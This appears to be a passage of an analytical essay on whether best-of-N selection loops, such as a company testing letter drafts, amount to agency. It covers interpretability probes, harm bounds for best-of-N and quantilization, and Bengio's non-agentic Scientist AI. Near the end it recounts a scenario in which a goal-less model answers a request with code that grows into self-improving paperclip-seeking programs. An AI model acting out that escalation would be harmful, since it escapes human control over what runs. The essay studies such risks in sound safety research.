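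DiFrisco and Gawne also argue against the idea that agency comes in degrees. Some biologists avoid a sudden origin of cognition by attributing a little of it to bacteria. DiFrisco and Gawne compare this to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly to a lesser degree, which doesn't explain how flight evolved. Their analogy is a good reason not to call a company with one draft slightly agentic. It works less well against comparing two drafts with ten, because defenders of degrees measure the same thing in both cases, namely how far the mailings shift when taste reverses. The shift is already 50 percentage points with two drafts, whereas the wingless ancestors of birds couldn't fly at all.

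#### Whether natural selection can own a goal

If an organism's goals aren't its own, the obvious alternative is that they belong to natural selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes between treating the organism as the agent in evolution and treating natural selection as the agent, personified as Mother Nature choosing among variants. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* quotes him as saying that in the first approach the goal, or "telos", "belongs to an evolved organism", and that treating the organism as an agent is meant to capture the fact that its traits are adaptive. Okasha considers the second approach harder to justify.

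One difficulty with treating natural selection as a chooser is that a chooser should have consistent preferences. When a trait's advantage depends on how many others have it, selection can lower a population's average fitness, so it is hard to name anything that selection reliably favors. The letter loop is easier to treat as a chooser because it always favors more replies over fewer.

This creates a problem for anyone who extends the argument about borrowed goals to all organisms. Natural selection is itself a kind of filter, though a cumulative one. If it can own the goals of the organisms it shapes, at least some filters can own goals. If it can't, those goals have no owner outside the organism, and it is odd to deny them to the organism because they belong to someone else. The argument is stronger for the letter company, whose managers wanted replies before the loop existed.

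#### Inherited agency and proper agents

Even so, a system can pursue a goal that it did not choose. A courier pursues a delivery although the sender chose the address. Unlike the letter loop, the courier could also refuse the job, or go home and play chess. DiFrisco and Gawne mention games and sports as examples of the new goals that people can set for themselves. But changing goals is a different ability from pursuing one.

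Everitt's idea of inherited agency, which he applied to thermostats and reflexes, suggests a position between having a goal of one's own and serving someone else's. When a commenter asked about an ant that fights for its queen, Everitt thought the ant probably wasn't quite a "proper agent", one that is agentic in itself. He thought a human would be one, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

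A system can inherit its goal, its way of adjusting to change, or both. The frozen program inherits its goal and can't adjust. The loop that runs trials also inherits its goal, but it adjusts when tastes change without being rebuilt. If adapting without being rebuilt were enough, the loop would be a proper agent and the ant would not, which Everitt presumably did not intend. People are better distinguished from the loop by the range of changes they can handle. If customers stopped opening their post, for example, the loop would go on mailing letters. This range is a matter of degree, and testing more drafts widens it only if one of them happens to suit the new conditions.

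In an abstract printed by Complexity Digest (2023), Richard Watson describes a more demanding way for an ability to belong to a system and not just to its design. The system acquires knowledge through experience by reorganising the relationships among its parts, and explaining this doesn't require assuming a system-level reward function that guides the changes. The letter loop uses a given score and keeps nothing from one campaign to the next, so it doesn't meet this description at any N. A loop that retrains its generator on winners learns from experience but still relies on the score.

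### Nothing inside represents the goal

A person who wants a reply has some idea of getting one. The sceptic's last argument is that the letter loop has no such idea, so it only appears to have a goal.

Arghal and colleagues looked for this kind of inner evidence in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model whose moves through grids they had also studied. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and trained a separate small network, called a probe, to predict from them what was in each square of the grid. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It was much better at finding the goal than at finding walls, and even on the largest grids its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average.

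Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's moves made sense given the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best available on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded one. These mistakes look like sensible actions based on false beliefs, but someone observing only the behaviour would have counted them as a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the agreement may be luck, since two of the four moves in an open grid are often equally good. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, at about 87%. Arghal and colleagues attributed this to blurred maps, and they matched the moves better when they allowed for several possible positions.

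The model's plans were also partly readable. After the model had reasoned about its task, a decoder could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. But longer plans were easier to read before the reasoning, when the decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

However, a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's choices only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map did not change them. It is therefore still unclear whether the model uses these maps to make its choices.

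#### Whether a written rule would count

The letter company's selector contains a line of code to the effect of "keep the draft with the most replies", which comes close to meeting one definition of an optimiser. The paper that prompted *Selection vs Control* defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it keeps water in without searching for anything. The company with a fixed scoring model qualifies even if it compares only two drafts, because the search and the scoring both happen inside its program. The company that runs trials is harder to classify. It stores an instruction to prefer higher counts, but it has to mail drafts to customers to learn which ones draw replies, so its search happens outside the program.

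The written rule does guide behaviour. With two drafts, if an engineer reverses the comparison so that the loop keeps the draft with the fewest replies, the share of alarming mailings falls from 75% to 25%. No change to a single layer of the language model had nearly as clear an effect. The counts can also be wrong, for instance when a clerk loses a bag of post, and the ability to be wrong about something is often taken as a sign of representing it.

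The loop has no map of its customers and no plan for reaching them. If the sceptic requires these for pursuing a goal, the loop doesn't qualify, however many drafts it generates.

But the requirement has awkward results for thermostats and plants. Demski observes that real thermostats explicitly represent a target temperature, while plants achieve complicated goals in complicated environments with no apparent representation of a target. A sceptic who requires only an explicit goal has to rank the thermostat above the plant. A sceptic who requires a map and a plan excludes both the plant and the letter loop. DiFrisco and Gawne would accept excluding the plant, since they reserve agency for creatures with complex minds, but most defenders of biological agency would not.

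### Whether the number of drafts matters

The four arguments depend very little on the amount of selection. Whether N is 2 or 1,000, each draft's tone is independent of the selector, the managers chose the score, and the same line of code applies it. Only the contrast between selecting and steering depends at all on N, because more trials affect more customers. Even there, deciding when to stop testing is what makes a company begin to steer.

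If the objection holds for every N, no number of drafts makes the loop an agent, and adding drafts doesn't bring it closer to being one. Measurements of strong selection can't refute the objection, because a sceptic can accept every figure for KL divergence, MEG and the shift in the causal test, and say that these measure how effective a filter is.

But a loop that doesn't pursue a goal at any N might still do so if its structure changed. Each argument relies on the loop lacking a particular feature: winning drafts that shape later ones, corrections made along the way, goals that the system can set for itself, or internal maps and plans that guide its choices. A loop could gain any of these without testing more drafts. A sceptic could correctly reply that it would then be more than a filter, but that would make the objection a structural threshold for agency rather than a reason to rule agency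 out.

A chess program also picks from a list of options that it didn't invent, in this case the legal moves. Its programmers decided that it should try to win, and its formula for scoring positions may be as simple as the letter company's rule. If these facts disqualify the letter loop, they disqualify the chess program however deeply it searches. To be consistent, the sceptic then has to say that a program that beats every human player isn't pursuing a win. A sceptic who finds that hard to accept needs a relevant difference between the two. The best candidate is the chess program's response to its opponent throughout a game, with each move limiting the next. The objection would then depend mostly on the distinction between selecting and steering, which a loop that tests letters on real customers already blurs.

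## What each account implies for limits on selection

Suppose an engineer at the letter company wants a useful tool that is not an agent, and has to decide how many drafts the tool should try. The two accounts lead to different advice, and following a mistaken one has a downside. None of the works discussed gives this advice about letters or does the arithmetic.

### Advice from the three accounts

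An engineer who trusts the causal test should send the first draft without testing any others, because the loop becomes an agent with respect to replies at N = 2. If the test puts the line in the wrong place, this caution needlessly gives up the second draft, which improves the mailings more than any later one. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites a similar result about queues. Picking the better of two queues, instead of joining one at random, greatly reduces the longest expected delay, while considering more queues adds little.

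Other threshold accounts allow any N, because a loop with 1,000 drafts still has no memory and does not maintain itself. The causal test also allows any N if the company replaces its trials with a fixed scoring model. These results could be falsely reassuring, because with 1,000 drafts, the high-scoring false threat of prosecution that appears in one draft in 1,000 goes out in most campaigns, whether or not the loop is an agent.

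On a continuum account, the engineer would choose a scale, such as MEG or KL divergence, and set a maximum. In the letter example, the engineer would lose almost nothing by setting a limit of eight drafts. But the scale may miss what matters, since MEG barely changes between N = 10 and N = 1,000 while the false threat becomes far more common. And if the causal test is right, a loop with a low score was already an agent. Tests at low N may also give little warning of failures at higher N. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that a flawed score fails in different ways as optimisation gets stronger, and that deliberate manipulation tends to appear last.

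Someone who accepts the filter objection would choose N on cost alone and hold the managers responsible for the score. If the objection is wrong, the company is running an agent that nobody supervises as one. Customers can come to harm even if the objection is right. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky's argument that Google Maps is a tool because it only scores possible routes and displays the best. The essay replies that so many drivers follow those routes that they change the traffic and can make driving in an area much worse.

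### A limit on harm for any N

The engineer can limit harm without deciding what an agent is. An output can win only if it is in the batch. If the generator produces it with probability p, the chance that at least one of N drafts is that output is at most N × p. Best-of-N therefore makes no output more than N times as likely as the generator does. Weighting each output by the harm it would do gives

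expected harm of the chosen output ≤ N × expected harm of a single draft

This holds for any selector, even one designed to pick the worst draft. But it requires that harm is never negative, so that one output's benefits cannot cancel another's damage.

Suppose one draft in a million is harmful and the company tries 100. The chance of sending a harmful letter is then at most 1 in 10,000. If that letter would cost £10 million, the expected cost per campaign rises from £10 with one draft to at most £1,000 with 100. The chance would be almost exactly 1 in 10,000 if the harmful draft outscored all the others, but much lower if it scored badly.

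The engineer can also use the bound to decide when to stop generating drafts. Each extra draft adds at most £10 of expected harm. If an alarming letter is worth £10,000 more to the company than a plain one, the ninth draft adds about £20 of expected benefit and the tenth a little under £10, so a cautious engineer would stop at nine.

### Harm from the trials

When the company tests drafts on real customers, some of them read each draft before the selector can reject it. Suppose there are 100,000 customers, each trial uses 100 of them, and the one-in-a-million draft harms everyone who reads it. Sending a single untested draft to everyone would harm 0.1 customers on average. With 100 drafts, the trials would harm an average of 0.01 customers, and mailing the winner to the remaining 90,000 would harm an average of at most 9. So the trials add very little harm if harm is proportional to the number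 of readers.

Trying a candidate even once can do harm. A letter might reveal another customer's medical records to its first reader, and a computer program might delete a database the first time it runs. Trying all N candidates then causes N times the expected harm of a single draft. Using the winner can cause as much again, so the limit on total expected harm is 2N times that of a single draft. A better selector can reduce the harm from using the winner but not the harm from the trials. Scoring candidates with a fixed model instead of trying them avoids the trial harm, though the model's predictions may be poor.

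### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a softer kind of selection called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution, here the generator's, and draws at random from the top fraction q. Outputs in that fraction become 1/q times as likely and the rest never appear, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 10 times if q is 0.1. If several outputs tie at the cut-off, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the quantilizer as choosing among them in proportion to their original frequencies.

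MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a system instructed to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. If crashing the market is the most profitable plan, a maximiser will choose it. A quantilizer will choose it at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution would. The same limit applies to a plan to build another, less restrained maximiser. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, whereas optimising as hard as possible might leave only bad apples to choose from.

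The letter company could approximate a quantilizer by testing N drafts and picking one at random from the best k. An output with probability p appears N × p times in the batch on average, and each copy has at most a 1 in k chance of being picked, so selection can multiply the output's probability by at most N/k. With 1,000 drafts and a random choice from the best 100, the one-in-a-million letter goes out in at most 1 in 100,000 campaigns on average. If the company always sent the best of the 1,000, the limit would be 1 in 1,000. All 1,000 drafts still go through trials, so quantilizing does not reduce the harm caused by the trials.

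With the same limit on harm, a quantilizer selects more strongly than best-of-N. These figures assume that no two outputs tie:

| | Best of 10 | Random choice from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on how much likelier any output becomes | 10 times | 10 times |
| Win rate against a fresh draft | 90.9% | 95% |
| Chance of an output from outside the top tenth | 35% | 0% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.40 | 2.30 |

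A limit on divergence and a limit on harm can lead to different decisions. In the letter example, a quantilizer that draws from the top half always sends an alarming letter, which gives it the highest possible MEG. If it ranks letters by the replies they actually get, it also adapts fully when taste reverses, yet selection makes no letter more than twice as likely as it was.

Sampling many drafts and discarding most of them takes a lot of compute. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer in the first place might take less, but how to do this is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

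### What the bound leaves out

The factor of N applies to a single round of selection. If the company retrains its program three times, each time to match the best of 100 drafts, a single draft from the final program is like the best of a million from the original. A letter that outscores everything else, but that the original program writes only once in a million drafts, would make up 63% of the final program's drafts.

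Small risks also add up over many uses. If each campaign has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful mailing, the chance of at least one in 10,000 campaigns is 63%, compared with 1% if the company had sent single drafts. The limit is weaker still when harm comes from a combination of outputs. A series of three letters might persuade customers to hand over their savings, though no one letter would. If the company picks each letter from 100 drafts, the series can become a million times as likely. Choosing the better of two options at each of 20 steps has about the same effect, which matters for software that selects every step of a long task.

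The most serious gap is that the bound multiplies the generator's risk, which the engineer may not know. To be 95% confident that fewer than one draft in a million is harmful, the engineer would have to check about three million drafts and find none harmful. After 3,000 clean drafts, the engineer can only say that the risk is probably below 1 in 1,000, which at N = 100 allows up to a 10% chance of harm. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty for quantilizers by asking where trusted distributions come from.

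### A predictor without goals

One response is to build a model that has no goals in the first place. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that generates theories to explain its data and uses them to estimate the probability of answers to questions. They give several reasons to expect that it would not become an agent:

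- Training uses fixed data and a fixed objective, so the system cannot improve its score by changing the world.
- Each consistent question has one correct probability, which leaves no freedom to pick an answer for its effects.
- Users can ask about an imagined world in which the answer has no influence.
- The system keeps no memory between questions.
- Theories that contain a hidden agenda are longer, and the system favours short ones. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable before it sees any data.

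Bengio and colleagues concede that one may view even a system that only answers questions as an agent, because its answers affect the world when people act on them. If several predictions would each come true if announced, choosing among them is a way to influence events. And if users ask for plans, sampling the most probable ones might mimic maximising a reward. Bengio and colleagues propose safeguards against these problems but say that emergent agency needs more research.

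*The Scientist AI*, a later paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, comes from LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio leads the research on this design. It treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's available actions, goal-directedness and intelligence. The paper proposes limiting the system's actions and goals while increasing its intelligence. This approach follows from a continuum account but doesn't include a cap on N.

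Their design is close to a selection loop. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, some of which may be misleading, and a neutral estimator judges them. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. This could help the letter company too. If a checker caught 99% of the harmful drafts before they were sent, the limit for 100 drafts would fall back to the risk of a single unchecked draft. But Fornasiere and colleagues also warn that the code around a neutral predictor can easily make it goal-directed.

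*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets rules for selection during and after training. Developers must not choose between versions of the predictor according to what happens when people use its answers, even to find the version that proved most accurate. After training, any selection step outside the predictor must follow explicit, audited criteria. One such step is a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

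Their main theorem has the same form as the N-times bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They group untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, causing harm requires a predictor to misjudge 100 moments in conversations with each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors in total. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making them all would be 10^−20,000. But the theorem does not assume independence, and errors with a common cause could be far more likely to occur together. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects.

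The engineer chooses N, but the 2026 paper acknowledges that C and R can't be computed directly in practice. The theorem therefore shows what would make a predictor safe, but not that any particular predictor is safe. The rules forbid developers from, for example, training 100 predictors and keeping the one with the best results in use, which could multiply the chance of a dangerous one by up to 100.

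The paper leaves the safety of agents built on top of the predictor to future work. A company could use the predictor to rank letters by expected replies, and the top-ranked letters would be alarming even though auditors could read the ranking criterion in full. The paper also addresses repeated use. Many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, so it suggests dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

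### Strong search without an agent

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that designers who focus on avoiding agents misunderstand the danger. It imagines a language model with no wants, no memory and no long-term plans. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that asks a language model for ideas, asks it for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

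In the story, the user doesn't run the program. In an alternative ending, the user runs it, and it grows into a network of programs that improve themselves in pursuit of paperclips. The model gave a good answer to the question, and an agent happened to be an effective way to get paperclips. It had no hidden goal of creating one. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can suggest calling another model instead. On this view, the danger comes from searching well over a wide range of options, and agents are only one way the results of that search take effect.

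The N-times bound partly supports this, since it depends on the amount of selection and not on whether the selector is an agent. But the bound would not have protected the user, because the request for a better way changed the prompt and so changed the probabilities of the model's answers. The risk of the first answer is therefore a poor guide to the risk of the second.

In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, one reader objects that agency and optimisation power are clearly not independent. The reader argues that people have to think while carrying out a plan as well as while making it, so it is misleading to imagine agency being added to a finished plan. The author replies that the program in the story does work step by step, but that producing a good next step is still different from wanting to take it.

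The letter example partly supports the objection, because the company that stops testing once it has seen both kinds of letter does better than one that always tests ten. But a company that tests a fixed batch of 1,000 drafts will usually find the false threat without responding to anything until the end.

Another commenter points out that many highly optimised outputs are harmless. An extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, for example, is only a number on paper. The author answers that such a measurement is safe because it can take so few forms, while a machine built to make it could take many, some of them dangerous. The engineer could apply this to the letters by restricting the program to wordings that a person has approved. If none of them contains a false threat, the company cannot send one, however many drafts the program tries.
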